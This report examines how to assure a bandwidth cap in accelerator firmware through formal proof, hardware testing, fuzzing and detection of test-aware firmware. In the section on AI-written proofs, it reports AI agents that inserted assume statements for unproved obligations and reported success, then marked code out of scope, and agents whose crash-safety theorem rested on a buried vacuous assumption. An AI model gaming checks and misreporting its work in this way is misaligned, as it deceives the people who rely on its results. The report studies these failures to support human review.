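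*Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026) describes how Verus, a verification tool for Rust, checks code. The engineer supplies the code, its specification and some hints, such as loop invariants. Verus translates these into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, the same kind of program that symbolic execution uses. For the limiter, the solver searches for values of the tokens, times and block size that satisfy the preconditions but break a postcondition. If no such values exist, the routine meets its specification. Each condition checked this way is called a proof obligation.

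When a solver fails to settle an obligation, engineers can use a proof assistant such as Isabelle or Rocq. A person or an AI system writes out the proof, and a small program checks every step. Only the checker has to be right, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how convoluted it is.

### Code without errors and code that does its job

Engineers call code "formally verified" after proving either of two properties, which *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) distinguishes. The much weaker one is the absence of run-time errors, such as arithmetic overflow, access beyond the end of an array, or use of an uninitialized variable. The stronger one is functional correctness, which means that the code does what its specification requires.

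Deleting the limiter's line that subtracts the block's size from the tokens would leave the code free of run-time errors but remove the cap. A run-time error can also leave the cap intact. If the firmware multiplied R by the elapsed nanoseconds in a 32-bit number, the product would overflow once the links had been idle for about 0.48 seconds. The wrapped product would be smaller than the true one, so the customer would lose tokens but the cap would still hold.

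A certificate for the cap therefore needs a functional proof of the limiter. It also helps if every other program that can write to the limiter's memory is free of run-time errors, because a stray write from any of them could add tokens.

### Proving the limiter's bound

The claim is that at most Rt + B bytes leave the chip in any period of t seconds. The proof uses P, the sum of the bytes sent so far and the tokens left in the bucket.

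1. The number of tokens stays between 0 and B. The bucket starts empty. Crediting can't raise the number above B, because the code takes the smaller of B and the new value, and can't lower it, because `now` is never earlier than `last`. The limiter subtracts a block's size only if there are at least that many tokens, so the number never becomes negative.
2. P grows by at most R per second. Releasing a block lowers `tokens` and raises `sent` by the same amount, so P doesn't change. Crediting tokens after d seconds adds at most Rd, and less if the bucket overflows.
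3. Take any period of t seconds and the first call within it. (If there is no call, no block leaves.) Just after this call credits its tokens, the bucket holds at most B, so P exceeds the bytes sent before the period by at most B. Every later credit in the period is for time that lies within it, so these credits add at most Rt.
4. At the end of the period, P therefore exceeds the bytes sent before it by at most Rt + B. The number of tokens isn't negative, so `sent` is no larger than P, and at most Rt + B bytes left during the period.

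With the repaired settings, this is the certificate's limit of 10 GB in any second. A solver can check steps 1 and 2 directly, since they are the routine's two postconditions. Steps 3 and 4 concern a whole sequence of calls, so an engineer would prove them in a proof assistant.

The third step works only because the limiter credits tokens immediately before each comparison. A seemingly harmless simplification, crediting them on a timer every 7 milliseconds, would break the bound. One second can contain 143 ticks, at 0, 7, 14, ..., 994 milliseconds, which together credit 1.001 seconds' worth of tokens. If the operator empties a full bucket just before the first tick, 10.009 GB can leave within a second. Anyone trying to prove the bound for this version would fail at step 3 and discover the problem.

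The version with the counter flaw, which subtracts a 32-bit total of bytes sent from a 64-bit total of bytes earned, fails at step 2. Suppose the chip has earned 4,294,967,296 bytes and sent 4,294,967,295, which leaves one token. The chip then sends a one-byte block, and the 32-bit total wraps to zero. The difference becomes more than four billion, which the code caps at one billion, a full bucket. Releasing a block should leave P unchanged, but P has risen by a billion. A solver would report the postcondition as unproved and might well give these numbers as a counterexample.

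A check for run-time errors alone could accept the flawed code, because counters like these are supposed to wrap. Both C and SPARK, the language NVIDIA uses for some of its firmware, have number types that allow wrapping.

The proof covers only the events in its model, and the model so far contains one routine. Direct reads of the GPU's memory by other devices never call `try_release`, so they bypass the cap while the theorem remains true. If the engineer adds such reads to the model, the proof will fail until the firmware handles them.

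The model also omits resets. If each reset fills the bucket, P can jump by up to B each time, and the bound for a period with n resets becomes Rt + (n + 1)B. If each reset empties the bucket instead, the proof works only if the reset also sets `last` to the current time. If it sets `last` to zero while the clock keeps running, the first call afterwards credits tokens for all the time since the clock started, which fills the bucket again.

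### NVIDIA's use of SPARK

NVIDIA already proves properties of some of its firmware using SPARK, a restricted form of the programming language Ada. SPARK's verification tool, GNATprove, works much as Verus does. The main account is *NVIDIA*, a case study that is also marketing, since its publisher, AdaCore, sells the tools. In late 2018 a small NVIDIA team spent three months converting nearly all of the code in two programs from C to SPARK. One program was a root of trust for code running on several other security processors, and the other resized protected regions of memory. NVIDIA had five developers trained in SPARK at the end of that trial and more than fifty by mid-2022.

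By then the company was using SPARK for the code that checks the authenticity and integrity of the whole GPU firmware image, and for parts of the boot ROM and of an embedded operating system's kernel. Most of the managers AdaCore quotes wanted code without run-time errors. One of them, James Xu, says about 70 per cent of common publicly listed vulnerabilities can't occur in SPARK. Cameron Buschardt, who was responsible for the embedded operating system, needed more, and his group proved that critical portions of the code match a model of what they should do. He calls his first attempts at such proofs "disastrous". Once the proofs worked, his SPARK modules ran as fast as the C versions.

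NVIDIA has also built a separation kernel for the small control processors in its chips. A separation kernel is a minimal operating system that keeps programs apart and lets them communicate only as a fixed policy allows. AdaCore's *Proving Safety at Scale* (2025), a report on a talk by two NVIDIA engineers at the hacker conference DEF CON, describes how NVIDIA uses SPARK to prove selected modules free of run-time errors. Conference Intel's *How to Secure Unique Ecosystem Shipping 1 Billion+ Cores?* (2025), a summary of a similar talk, calls the separation kernel itself "formally verified" but doesn't name the property proved. Which property it was could matter a lot. For example, Muen, an open-source separation kernel in SPARK, has a proof that its source code contains no run-time errors, which is a weaker result than a proof that it separates programs correctly.

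If the limiter ran in its own compartment, and NVIDIA had proved that no other compartment can write there, an evaluator would no longer have to trust most of the code on the same processor. The evaluator would need to see the separation theorem, though, not just a claim that the code is "formally verified". The SPARK code also calls C and assembly code. One of the engineers at DEF CON explained that the tool proves that the preconditions of such a call hold, but that developers have to test whether the foreign code meets its postconditions. The limiter's call to `release`, which signals the copy engines to proceed, may well be such a call.

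NVIDIA's own security staff have attacked the proved code. *When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link* (Moy, 2021) describes the attack, which Adam Zabrocki and Alex Matrosov presented at DEF CON in 2021. They decompiled the SPARK compiler's binary and looked for vulnerabilities. The weakness they found was in the processor's instruction set, RISC-V, an open standard that defines which instructions a processor understands and how it responds to them. When something goes wrong, a RISC-V processor jumps to an address held in a register called MTVEC. According to Binarly, Matrosov's company, the standard was ambiguous about this register, and an attacker with physical access could exploit the ambiguity by disturbing the chip at the right moment. The team did this on an NVIDIA chip.

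Moy, who works for AdaCore, was amazed that the attackers had to look outside the software. The result is evidence for the proofs, but it is a single exercise, and nobody has published how long the team searched the software before turning to the hardware. Moy also concedes that GNATprove doesn't detect a program running out of memory. In *when the ISA is the weakest link*, a message to a chip designers' mailing list, Falvo (2021) blames NVIDIA and not RISC-V. He writes that the standard requires a processor to start with interrupts disabled, and that the register's initial value would have been harmless if NVIDIA had followed it. Whoever is at fault, the proof depended on an assumption about the processor that the chip didn't meet.

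### The seL4 kernel

The best-known proof of functional correctness for system software is for seL4, a small operating-system kernel that isolates programs from each other. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and about 600 of assembly (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*). The original proof took about 20 person-years, and the proofs now run to roughly 200,000 lines.

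A limiter is much smaller than the seL4 kernel, whose proof took twenty person-years. At the same rate per line, proving 300 lines correct would take one person about eight months. This is a crude estimate, since a limiter avoids much of a kernel's complexity, but proving it correct requires a description of NVIDIA's hardware that seL4 never needed.

The first proof went only as far as the C code. The paper that announced it, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct. The project later added an automatic check that the machine code behaves as the C code specifies, so with the right settings nobody has to trust the compiler. microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* reports the extension of this check to RISC-V, the first 64-bit architecture to have one. An evaluator could use the same technique instead of binary equivalence, since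 a proof about the shipped bytes removes the need to rebuild the file from source.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains, and most of it has a counterpart on an accelerator.

| The seL4 proof assumes that | For the example limiter, somebody would have to establish that |
|---|---|
| about 340 lines of Arm assembly are correct | the instructions that read the clock and start the copy engines are correct |
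| the hardware behaves as the model predicts and nobody has tampered with it | the copy engines really wait for the limiter's approval |
| the kernel manages caches and address translation correctly | the limiter always reads the latest number of tokens |
| about 1,200 lines of boot code leave the kernel in a sound state | the links stay closed until the limiter is running |
| no device overwrites the kernel's memory by direct access | no other processor or device on the chip can write to the GSP's memory |

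The list shows where defects are likely to be. According to the seL4 project, users and testers have found no functional defect in the verified code since the team completed the proof in 2009, but they have found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. The project is reporting on its own work, but the kernel is open source and has many users who would notice defects. The record also suggests that once a proof exists, an evaluator should spend time on the items in the right-hand column.

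The seL4 proofs cover only certain configurations. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that a downloaded copy of seL4 is not necessarily verified, and that a verified kernel does not by itself make the whole system secure. The multicore versions had known defects and no proof. A vendor could similarly prove a limiter correct for one build and ship another, so a property certificate has to tie the proof to the firmware hash.

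### Verified isolation in the cloud

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, put a verified component into commercial service at the end of 2025. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) describes the component, a small Rust program that separates customers' virtual machines from one another and from the hypervisor, the software that manages them. AWS proved that each operation behaves as specified, that one customer's private data can reach another only through permitted flows, and that operations on one virtual machine don't alter another's private state. The models and proofs come to about 260,000 lines. Mulligan doesn't give the size of the program or the labour the proofs took, so the cost of verification can't be estimated from this result. AWS designed the program for verification from the start and still tests it.

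A vendor with a large existing program can't start over like that. In *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) split KVM, the hypervisor that is part of Linux, into a small core and a set of services that they treated as untrusted. They proved the security of the whole by verifying only the core. NVIDIA could do something similar with the GSP's main program by moving the limiter and the control of the links into a core that the rest of the program cannot override. The GSP would still accept 1,588 command types from the host, but an evaluator could ignore any that the core doesn't handle.

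### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, most of the cost of a proof was the labour of scarce specialists. AI systems now do much of this work, and they have improved quickly. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model that proved 51.67 per cent of 660 theorems from the seL4 project. The best earlier result, by GPT-4 on a different selection of theorems, was 27.06 per cent. *KVerus* (2026) combined a language model with tools that search a project for useful earlier results, and succeeded on 51.0 per cent of tasks taken from whole Rust projects. It also verified 23 functions in an operating system's memory manager that had no proof before. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) tested Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 on 827 proof tasks from eight Rust system projects. The model succeeded on about 94 per cent of tasks overall, with success rates ranging from 83 to 100 per cent by project, and the average cost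 per task ranged from under $2 to about $33.

All of these tasks came from projects that people had already organised for verification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, went further by using Anthropic's Claude Code agents to verify the kernel of xv6, a teaching version of Unix that nobody had designed for proof. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The proof covers the compiled binary running on the official mathematical model of a RISC-V processor, including multiple cores, interrupts, direct memory access by the disk, and sudden power failures. The work took the two MIT researchers 102 days from the first idea, and their AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000. The agents wrote over 1.2 million lines, and tools generated another 330,000.

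The proof exposed ten bugs in the kernel and one in a program that runs on it. In one of them, a file could have so many names that the counter tracking them overflowed, and deleting a name then crashed the kernel. The researchers also had to fix the numbering of processes, which relied on 32-bit numbers never running out. Both flaws resemble the limiter's, and both had remained through years of use by students and teachers.

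The proofs can also be repaired quickly when the code changes. Recompiling the kernel moves functions to new addresses, which invalidates proofs that mention the old ones. Across 25 updates that the researchers could measure, the agents repaired the proofs in a median of 35 minutes, and the slowest repair took about 12 hours. If that speed carries over to accelerators, a regulator could demand a new proof with every driver release, which would have been impractical given the effort seL4's original proof took. The speed may not carry over, because accelerator firmware is larger, its hardware is less well documented, and the figures come from two experts working under good conditions.

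Philipp's results are closer to NVIDIA's practice, because his agents wrote in SPARK. At the German security company secunet, he gave them only general direction while they wrote and verified encryption and network software. The software had 49,280 proof obligations. For one encryption scheme, he estimates six hours of supervision, against about six weeks for a junior developer working by hand. He puts the saving at 20 to 40 times, but calls this single comparison illustrative. Most of the code, including all the network protocols, is proved only to be free of run-time errors.

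### What a person still has to judge

When one of Philipp's agents couldn't prove some obligations, it inserted statements that told the tool to assume them, then reported success. He caught this in review and forbade it. The agent then began marking pieces of code as outside the scope of the proof, which he couldn't simply ban because it is sometimes legitimate. An evaluator should therefore have a tool list every assumption and every excluded piece of code, and have a person review the list, whether a human or an AI wrote the proof.

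A specification can also be wrong in a way that no proof detects. One of Philipp's agents swapped two inputs in the calculation of encryption keys for SSH, a protocol for logging in to other computers. The tool proved every obligation because nobody had specified the order of the inputs. The mistake surfaced when the first encrypted message failed against an independent program, OpenSSH. The specification for a bandwidth cap might similarly count only NVLink traffic, and there is no independent program that would fail to work with it and so reveal the mistake.

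Kaashoek and Zeldovich's agents proved a theorem that files survive a crash, but the theorem assumed that the disk returned to its factory contents at every restart, so it guaranteed almost nothing. The agents had recorded this assumption in a long list of details in a design document. The researchers hadn't read the whole document, and learned of the gap only when they asked whether the work was finished. A comparable mistake for the example limiter would be to use a model in which the chip never resets.

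*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) optimistically concludes that when proofs are easy to produce and a small trusted checker confirms that code meets a 25-line specification, engineers no longer need to read the code or the proof and can concentrate on whether the specification captures what they intended. A bandwidth cap suits this approach because its rule is short, but the definitions behind a rule can be much longer. For example, the statement of Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorem about console output rests on 4,627 lines of definitions, in addition to more than 21,000 lines of the official processor model.

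Those definitions can be wrong about the hardware, which is the main objection to making proof the standard of assurance. A theorem about a model guarantees nothing about a chip that behaves differently. Kaashoek and Zeldovich checked their model with 77 short test programs, which they ran on an emulator, a real RISC-V board and a simulated processor where the hardware allowed. They found 35 discrepancies. In one, the model's disk always carried out requests in order, while the emulator's disk could reorder them. They had to correct the model and repair the affected proofs.

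An accurate model of an accelerator would be harder to write, because the vendor keeps most of the documentation private. A regulator can still reasonably demand a proof of the limiter, since the routine is short and a failed proof points to the faulty step. But the regulator should accept the proof only with tests showing that the real copy engines, clock and links behave as the model assumes.

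## Testing enforcement on real chips

To find out whether the copy engines, links and clock behave as a proof assumes, the evaluator has to run a real accelerator at full load and measure how much data leaves it. The test uses the repaired example limiter, whose bucket refills at 9 GB/s, holds at most 1 GB and starts empty. The certificate allows at most 10 GB over NVLink and PCIe combined in any one-second period.

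Network engineers already have a method for testing limits of this kind. Constantine and Krishnan (2015), in *Traffic Management Benchmarking*, describe repeatable tests for equipment that restricts traffic. Constantine and Krishnan test each limiter alone before testing at full capacity, and they include a "burst hunt", a search for the largest burst that a limiter lets through. A plan for the accelerator can follow the same order, with extra steps for events that might switch the limiter off:

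1. Load each path alone: every NVLink connection in turn, then PCIe.
2. Load all the paths together and add up the traffic.
3. Push at the limit with bursts of different sizes after idle periods of different lengths.
4. Measure over different time windows, from a tenth of a second to several days.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 while the chip resets, recovers from an error, updates its firmware, splits into partitions and changes mode.

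### Loading the links and finding the limit

An H100 has 18 NVLink connections of 50 GB/s each. If half of that is outgoing capacity, any one of them could exceed the cap. Loading all the paths together would reveal whether a programmer had mistakenly given each path its own bucket. In that case, each path would pass when tested alone, but the 18 connections and PCIe could together send 190 GB in a second.

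The tester should load PCIe both by having the GPU's copy engines send data and by having a network card read the GPU's memory directly. The direct reads don't pass through the limiter, so if the vendor hasn't blocked them, the tester will see up to 64 GB/s on PCIe.

A token bucket's response depends on what the chip did just before the test. *Is Big Data Performance Reproducible in Modern Cloud Networks?* (2019) shows how much this can matter in Amazon's EC2 cloud, which limits customers' network traffic with a token bucket. The researchers built an emulator of the limiter, compared it with EC2's real behaviour, and ran the same programs with different numbers of tokens in the bucket. The performance of network-heavy programs varied widely.

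A tester who keeps the links busy throughout measures only the refill rate, and would pass a limiter whose bucket held 5 GB instead of the certified 1 GB. To measure the bucket, the tester leaves the links idle, sends data as fast as possible, and repeats this with longer idle periods until the burst stops growing. The certified bucket fills in a ninth of a second. After an idle period at least that long, the chip should send about 1 GB at full link speed and then continue at 9 GB/s, for a total of 10 GB in the first second.

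That total leaves no margin, so the instrument has to be precise. An instrument with a 1 per cent error could not reliably detect the excess caused by a chip clock running 1 per cent fast. The tester should also vary the chip's temperature and clock settings, in case they change the refill rate.

The certificate has to specify which bytes count toward the cap, because the choice can affect the results of tests with very small blocks. Every PCIe packet carries addresses and error-checking data as well as its contents, and these extras make up most of a packet with four bytes of contents. If the limiter counts only the contents while the instrument counts everything on the wire, the chip may seem to break the cap even though the limiter is working as designed.

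The choice of time window can also hide a violation. Suppose a faulty limiter renews its 10 GB allowance at the start of each clock second, as the example limiter did in its first form. A chip could send 10 GB at the end of one clock second and 10 GB at the start of the next. A tester who counted by clock seconds would record 10 GB in each and miss the one-second period containing 20 GB. The instrument should record traffic in slices of a millisecond or less, so that the tester can add up every possible one-second period.

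Longer windows reveal errors that build up. A correct limiter can release at most 91 GB in ten seconds, while the version with the 32-bit counter flaw would release about 117 GB. At 9 GB/s, a 40-bit counter with the same flaw would take about two minutes to wrap, and a 48-bit counter would take almost nine hours. A 32-bit clock that counts milliseconds wraps after 49.7 days. An evaluator can work out how long the test has to last from the counter and clock widths in the binary.

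### Measuring from outside the chip

The tester can't use the chip's own traffic counters for these measurements, because the limiter may depend on the same circuits. If a faulty circuit counted only half the bytes, the limiter would let 18 GB/s leave while the counter showed 9 GB/s. The counters are also accessed through firmware interfaces, so firmware that detected a test could report false readings.

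For PCIe, the tester can use a protocol analyser, a device that sits between the GPU and its slot and records the passing traffic with times from its own clock. NVLink traffic is harder to measure because NVLink is NVIDIA's own protocol, and a comparable instrument may not be on sale. One substitute is to send random data, which no circuit can compress, and run the evaluator's own program on the receiving chips to count the bytes that arrive while an outside clock times the transfer. The program would miss data sent anywhere it doesn't monitor, so the tester should use a test board on which the unused links are disconnected.

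The instrument must also be able to record rates far above the cap. Scher and Thiergart note that connections between GPUs inside a data centre often exceed 400 gigabits per second, or 50 GB/s. An instrument that could record only 10 GB/s would reach its maximum just as a violation began. A limit on a whole pod is easier to measure when it is built into the networking equipment, because inspectors with physical access can attach an instrument where the cables leave the pod.

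Petrie and Aarne consider a permanent version of independent measurement, in which a separate device in a spare PCIe slot reads the accelerator's memory. They warn that a sophisticated attacker might fake what the device reads, because the data passes through other components first. The same risk applies in a laboratory, so the analyser should be as close to the GPU's connector as possible.

### Resets and other interruptions

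The certified limiter starts with an empty bucket. If a programmer mistakenly makes the firmware's limiter start with a full one, an ordinary load test won't reveal the error, because both versions have a full bucket after a short idle period.

To look for it, the tester fills the bucket, loads the links and resets the chip within the same second. The chip sends its first 1 GB at once. If the reset stops traffic for d seconds and no tokens accumulate meanwhile, the chip earns 9(1 − d) GB during the rest of the second. The reset adds another 1 GB, so the total is

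1 + 9(1 − d) + 1 = 11 − 9d GB

This exceeds 10 GB only if the interruption lasts less than a ninth of a second, so a full reset that takes several seconds would not reveal the flaw. The tester has to look for faster resets, such as a command that restarts only the GSP or an error that restarts only the limiter's part of the firmware. If the operator can trigger ten near-instant resets a second, the resets add 10 GB/s, and the worst second contains twice the certified amount.

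| Test | Most data in any second, bucket starts empty | Most data in any second, bucket starts full |
|---|---|---|
| No reset | 10 GB | 10 GB |
| One reset that stops traffic for 3 seconds | 10 GB | 10 GB |
| One almost instantaneous reset | 10 GB | 11 GB |
| Ten almost instantaneous resets | 10 GB | 20 GB |

The tester would get the same result if the bucket started empty but the reset also cleared the time of the last refill. Measuring from outside catches both mistakes without the tester knowing which one the programmer made.

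An operator can also interrupt the chip without sending it an ordinary reset command. The threat model in Gu and colleagues includes an operator who rewrites the card's start-up firmware, detaches and reattaches the GPU, moves it from one virtual machine to another, or changes its configuration through the server's management controller, a small separate computer used for remote maintenance. Each of these belongs in the plan, as do errors the tester provokes, for example by briefly disconnecting a link or crashing the GSP's main program. The tester then checks whether data can leave before the limiter is running again.

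To test firmware updates, the tester installs a newer driver under load, then an older one, and measures the traffic throughout. According to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, each firmware file supports GPUs from one or more architectures. Firmware with the same hash may therefore run on chips with different links, so the tester has to repeat the plan on every model that the certificate covers. NVIDIA also writes that supported GPUs use this firmware "by default". The tester should find out whether the default can be changed, because a limiter on the GSP won't run if the driver does the GSP's work on the host.

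Partitioning divides one GPU among several customers. An H100 can be split into up to seven parts, so firmware that mistakenly created a bucket for each part would permit 70 GB in a second. The tester loads all the parts at once, then creates and removes parts while data is moving.

A change between confidential and ordinary mode takes effect only at the next reset, so the tester measures before the change is requested, between the request and the reset, and after the reset. Confidential mode blocks direct reads by a network card, so testing only in that mode would miss them.

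Events can also interrupt each other, as in the TDX flaw, where an attacker called a second command halfway through an import. Five kinds of event make only 25 ordered pairs, so the tester can try them all, though the result may depend on exactly when the second event arrives.

### Testing a usage log

To test the logging property, the tester runs workloads of known size and compares them with the records. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes about 2 billion operations, for example. After launching 100,000 kernels of known sizes, the tester checks that:

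- each launch has exactly one record, and the sequence numbers have no gaps
- no record sets a limit lower than the number of operations the kernel performed
- the chip halted every kernel that the tester designed to exceed its limit.

If the firmware lost one record in 10,000 at random, this test would have a more than 99.99 per cent chance of finding at least one loss. It would miss a loss that affects only one way of starting work, so the tester launches kernels through CUDA and through graphics software, from different virtual machines and partitions, and from kernels already running.

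The overflow test needs two runs because the chip should stop either when a record has waited more than 24 hours for a receipt or when storage is full. The collector is disconnected in both runs. At 10 kernels a second, the 24-hour limit should stop the chip before a gigabyte of storage fills. At 100 kernels a second, the storage fills in under three hours, and the tester can check that the chip stops without overwriting anything.

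The firmware may take less than a millisecond to write a log record, so random power cuts would rarely interrupt it. The tester can use an electronic switch to cut the power at a chosen delay after each launch command, increasing the delay by 10 microseconds each time. Covering 10 milliseconds takes 1,000 cuts, or about 33 hours if each restart takes two minutes. Each kernel sends a marker to a separate machine as soon as it starts. If a marker arrives and the restarted chip has no matching record, the log is incomplete.

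An operator can interfere with the connection selectively, so the tester needs to do more than unplug the network cable. The tester also lets records through but blocks the receipts, replays an old receipt, and sends one with an invalid signature. The chip should keep every record until a valid receipt for it arrives, and the collector should recognise duplicate records.

### Fuzzing

A test plan covers only events that somebody thought of. Fuzzing extends it with a program that generates huge numbers of inputs, many slightly malformed, and checks for failures. Most modern fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reaches, then keep and vary the inputs that reach new code.

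On an accelerator, the obvious targets for fuzzing are the commands that host software can send to the firmware, including the 1,588 types that the H100's GSP accepts. The fuzzer needs a way to recognise a failure, a difficulty known as the oracle problem. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) sees this problem as a link between fuzzing and formal methods. A fuzzer that looks for memory errors can rely on crashes or on checks that the compiler adds to the code, but a command that raises the limiter's refill rate from 9 to 90 GB/s doesn't cause a crash. The tester can instead use the written property of the cap, loading the links after each sequence of commands and checking with the independent instrument whether more than 10 GB left in any second.

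Testing is slow because each measurement takes a full second. Trying every ordered pair of the 1,588 command types once would take 29 days on one chip, or less than four days on eight. Trying every sequence of three would take 127 years on one chip. These figures exclude the different values each command can carry and the time spent restoring the chip between trials.

Published fuzzing of accelerators has mostly targeted the software around the chip. In *Moneta*, Jung, Jang and colleagues (2025) tested the drivers for NVIDIA, AMD and Arm Mali GPUs. They ran ordinary programs on a real GPU, saved complete copies of the running system, and restored them on a server without a GPU, where 128 fuzzers could work in parallel. In 24 hours they ran about 50.8 million inputs against NVIDIA's driver. They found ten previously unknown bugs, five in NVIDIA's driver, three in AMD's and two in Arm's.

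The fuzzer triggered one of the NVIDIA bugs with a single request to the driver, but only from a state that a real program had reached after 9,441 earlier requests. The request also had to contain three valid identifiers, which a fuzzer starting from nothing would have struggled to guess. Four of the five NVIDIA bugs appeared only when the researchers started from saved states. So a fuzzer for the limiter should also start with a chip that has been running real work, with full buckets, open links and several customers.

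Zou, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *StepStone*, fuzzed GPU drivers through the libraries that programmers normally use, such as CUDA. They had a language model read the libraries' documentation and describe each function in a form that a fuzzer could use, which cost about $1,200 for four libraries. A week of fuzzing found 11 new bugs, all in NVIDIA's driver. The researchers caution against comparing the vendors, because NVIDIA's driver has about 1.25 million lines of code, five times as many as AMD's, and they tested NVIDIA's driver on eight GPUs and AMD's on only one. Fuzzing has also exposed bugs in the software above the driver. *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (2026) reports 43 bugs in CUDA programs and traces 19 of them to widely used production libraries.

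There is much less evidence about the firmware itself. Google (2024) describes how its Android security team and Arm examined the firmware of the Mali GPU with fuzzing, formal verification and manual analysis. They found a flaw in code that checked the size of data before copying it into a buffer but, under very specific conditions, still wrote past the end. The team used this flaw to gain limited control of the firmware. Google doesn't attribute the discovery to any one of the three methods. On a chip with a bandwidth cap, a flaw like this could let an attacker write to the token count.

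Google also explains that such flaws can be easier to exploit in firmware than in a driver because control processors have little memory and speed to spare, so their firmware often lacks standard protections against memory errors. Google's *Further Hardening Android GPUs* (2025) recommends making flaws unreachable as well as fixing them, by exposing fewer driver functions to attack. A vendor could do the same for certified accelerators by removing commands that customers don't need, which would also give the fuzzer fewer combinations to try.

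Vendors also test their own products. The heise online article *Nvidia DGX Spark, NeMo* reports a critical flaw in NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small computer for AI work. NVIDIA credits its own Offensive Security Research team with finding it and at least seven other flaws, but doesn't state which method the team used.

Jung and colleagues recompiled the drivers from source code to record coverage and detect memory errors during fuzzing. An outside evaluator would have more difficulty doing this with firmware, because the recompiled file has a different hash and a production chip won't run it unless the vendor signs it. The vendor would have to supply a development chip or an emulator, and the evaluator would then have to reproduce every failure on the certified file. A clean result from the modified firmware would be weaker evidence about the certified file, because the added checks change the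 firmware's timing.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the evaluator runs 10,000 test sessions with randomly chosen loads and events and finds no violation. If a fraction p of such sessions broke the cap, the chance of seeing no violation would be (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.0003. The evaluator can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 0.03 per cent of such sessions break the cap. As a rule of thumb, this upper bound is three divided by the number of clean sessions.

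In a fleet of 100,000 chips that each run one session a day, that bound still allows up to 30 violations a day. Lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million sessions without a violation. At one minute per session, testing would take one chip 5.7 years, or 100 chips three weeks.

Testing more sessions doesn't help if they leave out the conditions that expose a flaw. If none of the 10,000 sessions included a fast reset, the 0.03 per cent figure doesn't apply to sessions that do. An operator who wants to break the cap also doesn't choose sessions at random, and can use the reset flaw in every session after discovering it.

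Rare trigger values are even harder to find by trial. Suppose the limiter stops working when a command contains one particular 32-bit number. There are about 4.29 billion possibilities, so at 1,000 trials a second the search takes up to 50 days. A 64-bit number would take up to about 585 million years, or 585 years with a million chips working in parallel. These times assume a quick check, such as reading the token count through a debugging connection. If each trial has to measure traffic for one second, the 32-bit search takes up to 136 years.

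A fuzzer that monitors the program's execution may need far fewer tries. If the firmware compares the number one byte at a time and the fuzzer can detect each match, it needs at most 256 tries per byte, or 1,024 for a 32-bit number. But this requires instrumented firmware, and the monitoring doesn't help if the firmware compares a hash of the number instead. Reading the code would reveal that some value triggers different behaviour, even if the reader couldn't work out which value.

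Published fuzzing results also show that it is hard to know when to stop. In one of Zou and colleagues' 24-hour runs, the fuzzer reached about 3,000 new blocks of code in the 14th hour, and its coverage was still growing at the end. Donaldson points out that the number of bugs a fuzzer finds depends as much on how reliable the software is, and how thoroughly earlier fuzzers have searched it, as on how good the fuzzer is. Finding nothing may therefore mean that the firmware is good or that the fuzzer is poor. Testers can help distinguish these cases by planting known faults, such as a bucket that starts full, in a test copy of the firmware and checking whether the fuzzer finds them.

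### Comparing testing with review and proof

The example limiter has had four serious flaws so far, and no single method reliably finds them all.

| Flaw | Testing | Review of the code | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 32-bit counter wraps and refills the bucket | Finds it in seconds at full load | Finds it if the reviewer compares the widths of the two totals | Finds it, because P rises when it shouldn't |
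| The bucket starts full after a reset | Finds it only with a reset that stops traffic for less than a ninth of a second | Finds it in the start-up code | Finds it only if the model includes resets |
| Another device reads GPU memory without using tokens | Finds it if the tester tries such reads and measures PCIe independently | Finds it by listing every path, but not by reading only the limiter | Misses it unless the model includes such reads |
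| A value for R in unmeasured memory overrides the certified one | Misses it on a board with normal settings | Finds it by tracing where R comes from | Misses it if the proof takes R as given |

Testing works best against the counter flaw, which a reviewer can easily overlook, and worst against the unmeasured value of R. A chip that reads 9 GB/s from its settings file passes every load test, even though somebody could write 90 GB/s into another memory chip. But once a reviewer has found that memory, the tester can write the higher value, load the links and show that H and C still match while the chip sends 90 GB/s. This demonstration is harder for a vendor to dispute than an argument about code.

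The methods also differ in how much work they take to repeat. Donaldson cites the seL4 team's report that updating the proofs after adding one new feature to the kernel took about a person-year. AI agents have since made such repairs much faster in some projects, but an automated test plan can run again on new firmware without anyone rewriting it. The evaluator can therefore run the full plan on every driver release, including releases that supposedly don't touch the limiter, and have people investigate only when a measurement changes.

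## Detecting firmware that behaves differently under test

An evaluator who runs the same automated plan on every driver release shows the vendor what a test looks like. This is a problem if the vendor doesn't want the cap to work. A chip without a cap is worth more to its buyer, so a vendor, or a government behind it, may want the certificate without the cap. Its firmware could enforce the cap in the laboratory and relax it everywhere else, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did for years with their exhaust controls.

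### How Volkswagen's software recognised a test

Before a car goes on sale in the United States, its manufacturer must show the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the exhaust meets legal limits. The manufacturer runs the tests itself, and the EPA repeats some of them. A driver runs the car in place on a set of rollers, called a dynamometer, following a prescribed speed from second to second. The main urban test lasts about 31 minutes and covers 11 miles. The speeds are public and the same for every manufacturer, so any laboratory can repeat the test. A manufacturer can therefore work out how far a car under test will have travelled at any moment.

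Volkswagen's engine software used that knowledge. Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It* (2017), reconstructed the logic from the binary code of the engine controller, which Bosch makes, and from Bosch documents that car enthusiasts trade online:

1. When the engine started, the software checked that the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil and the air pressure were within wide limits. If they were, it set a variable that the documents call the "acoustic condition", and the engine ran with its low-emission settings.
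2. As the car moved, the software compared the distance travelled with several pairs of curves. Each pair gave the shortest and longest distance that a car following a particular official test could have covered by that second.
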